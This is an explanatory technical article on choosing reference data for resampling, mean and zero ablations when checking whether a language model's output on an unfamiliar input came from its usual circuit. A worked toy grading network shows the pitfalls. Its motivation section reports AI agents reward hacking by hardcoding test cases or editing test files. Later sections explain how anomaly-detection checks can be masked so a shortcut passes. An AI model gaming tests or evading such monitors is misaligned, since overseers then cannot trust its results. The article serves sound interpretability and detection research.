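# Choosing reference data for resampling ablations when a new input is unlike the reference set

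## How a circuit is checked on one new input

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, which take a text and assign a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the subset of the network that produces it, called a circuit. They then judge the circuit by its average performance over many texts of the same kind.

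Someone running a model may want to know whether its answer to one particular input came from the circuit that normally produces such answers or from another part of the network. An average over many inputs does not show this. A fairly direct test is to replace everything outside the circuit with values that the network computed on other texts, then check whether the answer stays the same. This test assumes that the other texts are reasonable substitutes for the input, but the inputs people most want to test are often unusual.

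### Activations, components and circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. A component is any part whose output a researcher can replace: a head, an MLP layer, or a connection between two of them. Its activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Each head and MLP layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. The model uses the final sum to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and converts the logits to probabilities.

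Activation patching means running a model on one input while overwriting some of its activations with those from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component, such as an MLP layer, with the saved values. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. If the output doesn't change, the component may still matter for something the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a place. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify components that track language. The components that patching can identify therefore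 depend on how the two inputs differ.

Patching also runs in the opposite direction. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) start from the wrong prompt and restore components one at a time from the right prompt to find which component brings the answer back. The check on a new input instead overwrites activations on that input, as in the Colosseum example, to see whether the answer gets worse.

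Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate circuits with an invented example in which a model uses two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". The circuit consists of the head, the neuron and the connections between them, though real circuits are much messier. Someone who proposes this circuit claims that these parts produce the behaviour and that nothing else in the network matters for it. A replacement test can directly challenge only the second claim.

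### Three kinds of replacement, and causal scrubbing

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that should carry no relevant information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's activation on one sampled reference input. The three methods can lead to different conclusions about the same circuit, depending on what the component normally outputs.

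Papers use the term "resample ablation" differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as taking the activation from an input's paired counterfactual, a text that the dataset's designers wrote for that input. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take the activation from another input chosen at random from the dataset. An input from outside the dataset has no paired counterfactual, so whoever runs the check has to choose a reference for it.

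Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues developed at Redwood Research, makes every replacement that should not matter if a hypothesis is true and measures how much of the behaviour survives. It allows two kinds of swap. Suppose a network reads three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part E and the third number play no role. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input may replace its activation on the other. E's activation may come from any input. The full algorithm applies both kinds of swap recursively, from the output back to the input. The single-input check needs only the unrestricted swap, which it applies to everything outside the circuit.

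### The procedure

As a running example, suppose a language model answers addition problems and a program grades the answers. Given "37 + 45 =", the model adds the numbers and writes "82", which we can treat as one token. Some prompts also happen to contain the grading file, which lists the expected answers, and there the model may copy "82" from the file instead. Both methods earn full marks, so we can't tell from the grade which one the model used.

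The check starts from a trusted set of inputs, on which we know or are willing to assume that the model behaves as it does for the intended reasons. In the running example, these are sums where the model can't see a marking file. We call the new input x*.

1. Find a circuit C on the trusted set. Researchers typically patch components one at a time to see which ones matter, then replace everything outside the candidate circuit at once and confirm that the model still gets the trusted sums right.
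2. Run the unmodified model on x* and record its output, M(x*), a probability for every possible next token.
3. Draw a reference input r from the trusted set, say "21 + 17 =". Run the model on it and save the activations of everything outside C.
4. Run the model on x* again with those saved activations in place of its own. The parts inside C still compute from x*. Call the result C(x*, r).
5. Compare C(x*, r) with M(x*). The difference is the gap.
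6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with many different r, and keep all the gaps.

The notation follows *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which ablates connections instead of whole components. If the connection from X to Y lies outside the circuit, the method subtracts X's contribution on x* from the input to Y and adds X's contribution on r. This works because the residual stream is a sum. A component can therefore send its genuine output along connections in the circuit and a substitute along all others. All substitutes in a given run come from the same r, so they are consistent with one another.

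Step 6 is easy to skip but important. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested several published circuits, pairing each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 references. One of these circuits predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Seven of its ten worst pairs shared the same reference, a function with a parameter called "file", and the ablated model tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the input. A test using only that reference would have reflected the reference more than the input.

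The inputs x* and r may differ in length, so the code has to decide which positions receive which activations. The software library *reward-lens* (2026), built for models that score text, copies activations only at the positions both inputs share. If r is shorter than x*, the tail of x* keeps its own activations, and the run ablates less than its operator may think.

### Two measures of the gap

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two outputs over the whole vocabulary. Write M(v) and C(v) for the probabilities that M(x*) and C(x*, r) give to token v. Then

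KL gap = sum over all v of M(v) × log( M(v) / C(v) ).

It is zero when the outputs agree exactly and positive otherwise.

The logit difference looks at two tokens only, a chosen answer and a chosen rival. In the running case the answer is "82", and a sensible rival is "38", the answer to the reference sum, since any leakage from r would push the model that way. The gap is the change in this difference:

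LD gap = [logit of "82" − logit of "38"] in M(x*) − [logit of "82" − logit of "38"] in C(x*, r).

Suppose for simplicity that only these two tokens have any probability, and the unmodified model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Ablation changes both probabilities to 0.5. With natural logarithms, the KL gap is 0.37 and the LD gap is 2.2. If ablation had instead changed them to 0.99 and 0.01, the KL gap would be 0.14, still positive, but the LD gap would be −2.4. The negative LD gap shows that the replacements made the model more confident in its own answer, so something outside the circuit had been reducing that confidence.

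KL counts every change in the output, including irrelevant ones such as a shift between a space and a line break. The logit difference ignores every token except the two it compares, even if a third has overtaken both. It can also shrink because the replacements have damaged the model and flattened its output, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits too. Where metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers it to counting how often a patch flips the answer, a count that could only be yes or no on a single input. Computing both gaps takes almost no extra compute once the runs are done.

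### Percentage of loss recovered

Published work on circuits often reports a normalised score in place of a raw gap. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. Chan and colleagues compare three average losses: that of the original model, that of the scrubbed model (the model after all the replacements), and a randomised loss, which they get by shuffling the correct answers among the model's outputs. Then

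% loss recovered = 100 × (scrubbed loss − randomised loss) / (model loss − randomised loss).

With a model loss of 0.2, a randomised loss of 2.2 and a scrubbed loss of 0.6, the score is 80%. If the scrubbed loss were 0.1, the score would be 105%. A score can exceed 100% because some attention heads consistently lower the probability of the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because an analyst who has found half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to have recovered everything. The score can fall below zero when the scrubbed model does worse than shuffled answers would. Chan and colleagues themselves treat the score as an aid for comparing losses and warn against reading much into it as a fraction.

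Researchers still use variants of the ratio with other baselines. Chan and colleagues use shuffled answers as the baseline, while *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses a model in which every attention head and MLP neuron is set to its mean activation. A score of 80% under one baseline therefore has no fixed equivalent under the other.

On one input the ratio can be useless because its denominator may be close to zero. For example, if the model's loss is 0.50, the baseline loss is 0.52 and the scrubbed loss is 0.60, the replacements have changed the loss by 0.1, but the formula gives −400%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with a related normalised score for unfaithfulness. For a circuit fitted to a single sample, the score was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 when the circuit grew, although adding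 connections should make it more faithful. The paper attributes the extreme values to the normalisation, because the circuit's logits were not wildly different from the model's. The raw gap is safer for judging the circuit on x*, and it doesn't require a correct answer for x*, which may not be available.

### Why anyone wants the check

Reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores for the wrong reason, is a current concern. A team including Jayson Lynch and Jonathan Rosenfeld built *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tasks in which an AI agent can score points by hardcoding the test cases or editing the test files. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates of such behaviour for leading models. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2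 to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, but the problem persists.

*EvilGenie* detects hacks from outside the network, using extra tests the agent has not seen, a check for edited files, and a language model as judge. The judge does very well in unambiguous cases. A monitor can also use the network's internal activations if its builders have examples of the bad behaviour. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from one model tuned on benign data and one tuned entirely on reward hacks. The circuit check needs trusted inputs but no examples of cheating, which is an advantage when nobody knows what form the cheating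 will take.

The general problem is called mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. Normally the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps in a fake or tampers with the cameras, they still show a diamond, but for a different reason. Christiano states the problem generally for a function f that gives a number for each input, a training set on which f varies about its average E[f], and a new input x*. He asks how much of f(x*) − E[f] is explained by the "normal reasons", meaning those that explain the variation on the training set.

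In the running example, f could be the logit difference in favour of the right answer. Suppose it averages 6 on trusted sums, is larger for easy ones, and is 9 on x*. The normal reasons explain the extra 3 if x* is an easy sum and the model added, but not if the extra 3 came from the marking file. ARC is trying to develop a formal theory of such reasons, which it calls heuristic arguments, but Christiano says causal scrubbing might fill the same role.

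One proposal is to search for a circuit that recovers most of the loss under causal scrubbing on trusted data, then flag any new input on which the scrubbed loss is much worse than on the trusted data. The test can be run from a list of the circuit's parts, without understanding what the circuit does. The search over possible circuits takes the most computation. A small obstacle is that computing the loss requires a correct answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) handles the same obstacle by using the model's own prediction as the label. If the circuit check does the same, the scrubbed loss on x* is high exactly when the circuit on its own gives little probability to the answer the full model chose, so this loss is very nearly the gap of step 5.

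Keenan and colleagues perturb the network's parameters slightly, instead of using circuits, and check whether the losses on trusted examples rise and fall together with the loss on x*. They state the same task, which is to decide, given a trained model and a trusted set, whether an output arose from mechanisms at work on that set or from one absent from it. Their example is an image classifier that answers "airplane" either because it detects an airplane or because someone trained it to respond to a checkerboard pattern.

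### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Christiano explicitly targets outliers in how f handles x*, which need not be outliers among inputs. For example, a sum inside a long German word problem is off-distribution for a trusted set of short English prompts, but the model may add the numbers exactly as it always does. The model may also handle a prompt that looks like the trusted ones in an unusual way, such as answering "37 + 45 =" from memory because it memorised that particular sum in training. A visible marking file in the input is also weak evidence of unusual handling, because the model may ignore it.

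The check has access to none of this directly. It returns a gap, and the gap can mislead in two ways.

A spurious failure is a large gap on an input that the model processes for the intended reasons. Suppose the addition circuit depends on parts outside it to detect that the text is German and locate the numbers. The trusted prompts were all short and English, so the circuit search left those parts out. Replacing their activations with ones from "21 + 17 =" removes the information the circuit needs. The model can then no longer produce its answer, so it appears to have been cheating even though it did the arithmetic as intended.

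A masked failure occurs when the gap is small for an input even though another mechanism produces the output. The heads that carry digits from the sum to the answer position might also carry digits from the marking file. Because these heads belong to the circuit, the ablation doesn't replace their activations, and the model still outputs "82".

How much each error matters depends partly on how common cheating is. If a model hacks 0.8% of the time, 1,000 high scores contain about 8 hacks. A check that wrongly fails 5% of the honest ones will flag about 50 of them, so the person reviewing the flags will spend most of their time on honest arithmetic.

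## A worked example: three new inputs and five replacements

Both errors appear in the invented network below, which is small enough to work through by hand. It has three components and we know exactly what each does, so we can compare the check's result on every input with the correct answer. We usually don't know the correct answers for an ordinary language model, so researchers who want them have to build them in, as Liu and Chen did in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) when they planted hidden pathways in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

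### The network and its circuit

Suppose the network grades written answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Each answer has a quality q, a length factor k (1 is the usual length, 4 is four times as long) and a shortcut strength h. The shortcut could be a stock phrase that the network has learned to reward whatever the rest of the answer contains. Without the phrase, h is 0. The three components compute

A = q × k, K = k, H = h,

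and the network outputs the score

y = min(1, A / K + H).

A measures the total amount of good material, which grows with length. Dividing A by K recovers the quality, so an honest answer gets a score equal to q. The score can't exceed 1, and the network replaces any K below 0.01 with 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero.

The trusted answers are all honest and close to the usual length, half with k = 0.9 and half with k = 1.1. Their quality ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. A researcher who studies only these answers proposes that A is the whole circuit.

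To test this, the researcher keeps A and takes K and H from another trusted answer. The gap, here the absolute difference in score, is largest when q = 0.6, k = 1.1 and the reference has k = 0.9. A is then 0.66, and the score changes from 0.6 to 0.66 / 0.9 = 0.733, a gap of 0.133. The researcher sets the tolerance at 0.15, so every trusted answer passes.

The hypothesis misdescribes the network, which divides by K, but it passes because K hardly varies on the trusted set. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats "this part doesn't matter" as a claim about a particular dataset. It means the behaviour may depend on the part having its usual range of activations, but not on which input they came from. That is nearly true of K here. A also nearly equals q on these answers, and causal scrubbing can't reliably separate two features that are highly correlated in the data.

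### Three inputs, five replacements

The researcher now checks three new answers.

1. An honest long answer: q = 0.5, k = 4, h = 0. The components give A = 2, K = 4 and H = 0, so y = 0.5.
2. A shortcut at ordinary length: q = 0.1, k = 1, h = 0.8. Here A = 0.1, K = 1 and H = 0.8, so y = 0.9.
3. A shortcut in a long answer: q = 0.225, k = 4, h = 0.675. Here A = 0.9, K = 4 and H = 0.675, so y = 0.9 again.

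A good check would pass the first input and fail the other two. The table gives the score after each replacement of K and H, with A unchanged. Matched references have a length factor within 10% of the new answer's. Clean references are known to be honest. Nobody has vetted the others, which all happen to contain the shortcut at strength 0.675. Where a row covers several references, they all give the same verdict.

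| Replacement for K and H | Input 1: honest, long (y = 0.5) | Input 2: shortcut, ordinary length (y = 0.9) | Input 3: shortcut, long (y = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the trusted set | 1.00, fail (wrong) | 0.09 or 0.11, fail (right) | 0.82 or 1.00, pass (wrong) |
| Trusted mean (K = 1, H = 0) | 1.00, fail (wrong) | 0.10, fail (right) | 0.90, pass (wrong) |
| Zero (K becomes 0.01, H = 0) | 1.00, fail (wrong) | 1.00, pass (wrong) | 1.00, pass (wrong) |
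| Clean matched references | 0.45 to 0.56, pass (right) | 0.09 to 0.11, fail (right) | 0.20 to 0.25, fail (right) |
| Unvetted matched references (H = 0.675) | 1.00, fail (wrong) | 0.77 to 0.79, pass (wrong) | 0.88 to 0.93, pass (wrong) |

### Replacements from the trusted set

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can change a model's output. Deletion removes information about the input that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model either treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that did not occur in training. Li and Janson estimate that spoofing accounts for more than four fifths of the resampling gap for a typical component on one GPT-2 task.

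Both effects are easy to see with the mean replacement. It sets K to 1 and H to 0, so the score becomes q × k. The original score was q + h. As long as neither score reaches the cap of 1,

gap = | q(k − 1) − h |.

The first term is the spoofing error, which comes from signaling to the network that the answer has the usual length, and the second comes from deleting the shortcut.

Input 2 does have the usual length, so the first term is zero and the gap is the whole shortcut, 0.8. This is how the check is supposed to work. Resampling gives almost the same gap, between 0.79 and 0.81.

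Input 1 has no shortcut to delete. The network divides A = 2 by 1 instead of 4, gets 2, and caps the score at 1. The entire gap of 0.5 is due to spoofing. This can also happen when an answer is less than four times the usual length. With q = 0.5, the mean replacement starts to fail honest answers once k exceeds 1.3.

On input 3 the two errors are equal and opposite. Deleting the shortcut lowers the score by 0.675. Giving the network the usual length in place of the answer's own raises A / K from 0.225 to 0.9, which adds the 0.675 back. The gap is therefore zero, even though three quarters of the original score came from the shortcut. Without the shortcut, the same answer would score 0.225 before the replacement and 0.9 after it and would fail, so adding the shortcut turns a fail into a pass.

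The cancellation doesn't have to be exact. With this quality and length, the mean replacement passes any shortcut stronger than 0.525, partly because the cap stops the original score from rising far above 0.9.

Cancellation is a known weakness of causal scrubbing, though the published examples mostly involve averages. In one example from *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a model should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but it always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit recovers 100% of the loss, because the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would expose this error but doesn't help with input 3, where the cancellation happens within a single input. A commenter on the post foresaw this case and thought it less likely in practice. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit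 Discovery of LLMs* points out more generally that a circuit and a model may compute very different functions that happen to agree on the one input tested.

A different constant wouldn't help much. Li and Janson propose replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage on average. Fitted to the trusted answers, that constant would be close to 1 for K and close to 0 for H, and all three verdicts would stay the same.

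Checking whether the replacement values look normal doesn't help either. *reward-lens* can measure how far a patched activation is from its component's usual distribution, and by default it flags anything more than 2 standard deviations away. A substitute K of 1 is exactly at the trusted mean, so it isn't flagged. The problem on input 1 is that K = 1 is now paired with A = 2, a combination that would normally mean a quality of 2.

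The same distance is more useful when applied to the new answer's own activations. K has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the trusted set, so K = 4 is 30 standard deviations from the mean, a clear warning that the references don't suit the input. But the warning is identical for inputs 1 and 3, so we can't use it to tell which is honest. In this network we could look at H, which is 0 on every trusted answer, but real models don't have a component labelled as the shortcut.

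### What the failure on input 1 does show

The failure on input 1 is a false alarm about cheating, but it does reveal a flaw in the hypothesis that only A matters. K matters whenever answer length varies. The trusted set could not show this because its answers were all about the same length.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends this kind of test for interpretability claims, by changing the inputs in a controlled way that preserves the supposed mechanism and checking whether the explanation still predicts the behaviour. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that simplified versions of a model could match it well on familiar inputs but less well on tests of generalisation.

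So a researcher who sees input 1 fail should revise the circuit, but should not conclude that the answer came from cheating. ARC describes the same difficulty with its example of a diamond in a vault. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the training examples, a new defence against a robber and tampering with the cameras are both new reasons for the diamond to appear safe. A detector may therefore treat the defence as just as suspicious as the tampering, even though the defence does protect the diamond.

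In the invented network, the repair is easy because including both A and K in the circuit leaves only H for the check to replace. With H = 0 from any trusted answer, the gaps on the three inputs are 0, 0.8 and 0.675, and all three verdicts are right.

### Zero

Zero ablation makes K as small as the network allows, so the network divides A by 0.01 and every score reaches the cap. The verdict then depends only on the original score, which must be at least 0.85 to be within 0.15 of the cap and pass. Inputs 2 and 3 pass because their shortcuts gave them high scores, and input 1 fails because it scored 0.5 without a shortcut.

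At least a researcher can find this problem in advance by trying zero ablation on the trusted answers. They all fail, with gaps from 0.4 to 0.9, which shows that the method shouldn't be used with this circuit. The same test doesn't reveal the problem with resampling, which works well on the trusted set and breaks only when the length changes.

Zero ablation can still be useful earlier, when searching for the circuit. Zeroing K ruins the scores even on trusted answers, so a search that used zero ablation would have kept K, and the later check would have worked. Resampling K does little damage on those answers, so a search based on resampling can leave K out.

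*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a real instance of this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection carries information about position, which the program needs. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, but resampling leaves it intact because it is the same for every input. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so it penalized three resampling-based search methods for omitting it. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resampling requires as the standard and had all three methods ablate connections. Each method then recovered that circuit perfectly. They conclude that there is no single correct circuit until someone specifies the ablation.

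### Matched references

Clean matched references give the right result on all three inputs because they remove most of the spoofing. For a long answer, K now comes from another long answer and is between 3.6 and 4.4, so dividing A by K gives roughly the true quality. For an honest answer, the error is at most q / 9, which is 0.056 on input 1 and well within the tolerance. H still comes from an honest answer, so the replacement deletes the shortcut on inputs 2 and 3 without the lost score being restored elsewhere.

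The match also changes the claim under test, because the replacement K still carries the new answer's approximate length. Li and Janson call this partial ablation, and they warn that the remaining information may help the model perform the task. We want that here, because length is a legitimate part of grading. But a pass on input 1 now supports only the claim that nothing matters except A and length, which is weaker than the claim that only A matters.

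The trusted set has no answers near k = 4, so the clean long references must come from elsewhere. Redwood Research lists this among the limits of causal scrubbing, which can't test a swap between inputs that share a property if the dataset has no other input with that property. Someone has to write new long answers or vet existing ones, and decide which features to match.

Skipping the vetting reverses all three verdicts. On input 1, the reference adds a 0.675 shortcut to an honest answer and raises its score to the cap. On input 2, the replacement swaps a 0.8 shortcut for a 0.675 one, which changes the score by at most 0.134. On input 3, the old and new shortcuts are equally strong, so only the small difference in length changes the score.

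A pool in which every reference contains the shortcut is an extreme case. If only one reference in ten contained it, nine runs in ten on input 2 would still show a gap of about 0.8. But a badly contaminated pool could arise naturally, for instance if someone collected long answers by picking those with high scores. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that someone building a detector has no labels showing which inputs outside the trusted set are anomalous. Matching those inputs on length does not provide the labels.

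## Zero, mean and resampled replacements on an unfamiliar input

Each component of the invented network output a single number, which hardly varied across the trusted answers. A component of a language model outputs hundreds or thousands of numbers at every position in the text. Some of these vary across trusted inputs, and others stay almost fixed. Zero, mean and resampled replacements treat the almost fixed numbers differently, and this matters most when x* comes from a kind of text where those numbers have other values.

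### What each replacement deletes, keeps and adds

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the current input's deviation from that average. For an input unlike the reference set, it helps to split the deviation again:

a(x*) = m + s + d.

Here m is the component's average over the reference inputs. The shift s is the difference between m and the component's average over inputs of the same kind as x*. The remainder d is particular to x*. If x* resembles the reference inputs, s is close to zero.

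Suppose x* is the addition problem inside a long German text, the references are short English sums, and a component outside the circuit outputs three numbers. The first is 1 for English and −1 for German. The second is 5 on every text, and later layers rely on it. The third depends on the wording and averages zero. On x* the component outputs (−1, 5, 0.3), so m = (1, 5, 0), s = (−2, 0, 0) and d = (0, 0, 0.3).

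| Replacement | Example value | Deletes | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | m, s and d | nothing | a value that later layers may never have received |
| Trusted mean | (1, 5, 0) | s and d | m | an English signal in a German text |
| Resampled from the trusted set | (1, 5, −0.8) | s and d | m | the same English signal, plus details of r |

On a familiar input, mean ablation removes only d, as intended. On the German problem it also removes s, so the circuit receives a signal for English while processing German words. Resampling has the same effect on every draw because every reference is English, so drawing more references from the same set doesn't help. Zero ablation removes the language signal without inserting a false one, but it also removes the 5, which the circuit needs in any language.

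In 2024, Miller and colleagues described this property of mean and resample ablation as useful. Both methods delete what varies across the reference distribution and preserve what is constant, so a researcher can study a narrow task without explaining general language processing. Their main case was indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name must come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted. This advice assumes that the tested prompt shares the references' context. On the German problem, mean and resample ablation take for granted the context of a short English sum.

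The choice of replacement affects results even on ordinary inputs. The researchers who found the IOI circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues repeated the test with resampled activations, recovery was systematically lower. Other small changes, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, took some scores above 100% or below zero. The circuit also scored higher when they averaged over more prompts to compute the mean.

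Some studies use means from text unlike the input. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) adapts language models to low-resource languages, and its main tests replace heads with their average activations on the source language while the model reads other languages. Results were more variable when the tests were repeated with zeros. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, zeroing every head outside the circuit preserved 57% of the full model's accuracy. Zeroing every head outside a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved 44%, although removing that set reduced the model's accuracy by only 4%, compared with 35% for the circuit. A good score under zero ablation can therefore come from redundancy, or from silencing heads that interfered with the answer.

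Differences in length cause a more practical problem for mean ablation. Li and Janson compute a separate mean at each position of the text. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. If x* is longer than every reference, its extra positions have no mean, and whoever runs the check must choose a replacement value, which zero ablation doesn't require. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* fills these positions with the component's average over all positions.

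### The average activation and the average output

Mean ablation and resampling draw on the same reference activations, but they average at different points. Write f(a) for the network's output on x* when the ablated component has the value a. Mean ablation computes

f(E[a]), the output at the average activation.

Averaging the outputs of many resampled runs gives

E[f(a)], the average output over sampled activations.

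If everything after the component only adds and scales, replacing its output with the mean gives the same result as averaging the results of resampled replacements. Under that assumption, the mean is also the best constant replacement when the loss is squared error, as Li and Janson note. Transformers aren't linear, so the two results can differ, for example when a later unit has a threshold.

Suppose a unit in the circuit receives an input c from the rest of the circuit and an input a from a component outside it. The unit outputs 1 if c + a exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. On the reference inputs, a is 0 or 2 equally often, so its mean is 1. On trusted inputs, c is at most 1, so the unit outputs 0 whether a is replaced with its mean or with a resampled value.

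Let x* have c = 1.5. Under mean ablation the sum is 2.5 and the unit outputs 0. Under resampling the sum is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.5, so the unit outputs 0 or 1 with an average of 0.5. With c = 2.5, mean ablation gives a sum of 3.5 and an output of 1, while the resampled average is still 0.5. If the component's true value on x* was 0, the unit's true output was 0 in both cases. Mean ablation then leaves the output unchanged when c = 1.5 and flips it when c = 2.5, while resampling changes it in half the runs at either value. These differences did not appear on the trusted set because c was too far from the threshold there for the choice of replacement to matter.

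The order of averaging also affects the KL gap. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. One reference changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, and another changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. Each run has a gap of 0.51, but averaging the two outputs first gives a gap of zero. The check should therefore compute the gap for each run before averaging.

Averaging also removes relations between components. Suppose two components outside the circuit each output 1 and −1 equally often, their outputs always match, and a later unit multiplies them. The product is always 1, and it stays 1 if both substitutes come from the same reference r. It becomes 0 if both substitutes are means, and may become −1 if each comes from a different reference. Redwood Research considers both joint and separate sampling reasonable, but as tests of different hypotheses. Separate sampling permits more swaps,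 so it tests a more specific claim. The check on x* uses a single r per run, but the substitutes may still be inconsistent with the parts that compute from x*.

### Redwood Research's arguments for resampling

Redwood Research prefers resampling to zeros or means for testing the claim that a component doesn't matter. Its three arguments all concern inputs from the same dataset as the replacements.

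One argument for resampling is that it uses plausible values. If a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, where the component never produces a value, and zero may be even further from the ring. A resampled activation is always one that the component really produced. This holds even when x* is unfamiliar, but only for each component taken separately. Li and Janson point out that a network's internal activations nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination the network has never computed. They consider this harmless where later layers would treat the old and new values alike. This is less likely when the reference comes from another kind of text. Resampling on x* therefore keeps some of its advantage over zeros and means, but a plausible value may still be badly wrong for the text around it.

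Redwood Research also argues that zero and mean ablation affect measured performance unpredictably. In its example, a model that predicts a number happens to give larger answers when an irrelevant module's output is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation then worsens the score on inputs where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the module look useful, and improves the score where the model guesses too low. Resampling avoids both errors because the module still takes its usual values.

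This argument fails when x* is outside the reference set, because values typical of the references are not typical of x*. Suppose the module adds 1 or −1 at random on short inputs but outputs 5 on long ones, which the circuit later subtracts. On a long x*, resampling from short inputs always lowers the answer by 4 or 6. This is the kind of consistent bias Redwood Research wanted to avoid. Comparing the result with M(x*) instead of a correct answer prevents the bias from looking like an improvement, but the bias still produces a large gap on a benign input.

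Redwood Research illustrates the remaining argument, which concerns variation, with three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. It normally relies on M1 and M2, but when dropout removes M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If a researcher replaces M2 with zero, or with its mean when that mean is also zero, M3 takes over and M2 appears not to matter. Resampling M2 makes performance significantly worse, which shows that the model was using it.

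Suppose M2 outputs 1 or −1 to indicate which of two answers is right, and M3 supplies the same signal only when M2 outputs 0. Zero and mean ablation both set M2 to 0, so M3 restores the answer. Resampling gives M2 the wrong sign half the time, and M3 stays off because M2's output isn't 0, so the answer flips in half the runs.

The argument depends on M2 varying across the reference inputs. In one version of the marking-file example, M2 copies the answer from the file and outputs 0 when there is no file, while M3 adds the numbers only when M2 outputs 0. The trusted sums contain no file, so M3 computes their answers and a circuit search finds it. On x*, M2 copies "82" and M3 is inactive. Because M2 outputs 0 on every trusted reference, resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation all replace its output with 0. M3 then adds the numbers and outputs "82", so the gap is zero even though the original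 answer was copied. Resampling therefore loses the advantage that Redwood Research claims for it when the trusted inputs never trigger a mechanism. This masking requires M3 to belong to the circuit, since the check overwrites everything outside it.

Backup heads exist in trained models too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and compares rankings by AUC, the chance that a ranking places a true backup head above another head. Guessing would score 0.5. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means and 0.691 with resampled activations. The paper's own method, which accounts for the effect of ablating heads together, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with every replacement it tried. Finding a backup isn't quite the same task as noticing that M2 matters, but resampling gave no advantage over means here,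 and the choice of which heads to ablate together made more difference than the replacement values.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that does the least damage. For a component A, it uses

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ],

where M_A(X, a) is the model's output on X with A set to a, L is a loss such as the KL divergence, and the average runs over the reference inputs. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

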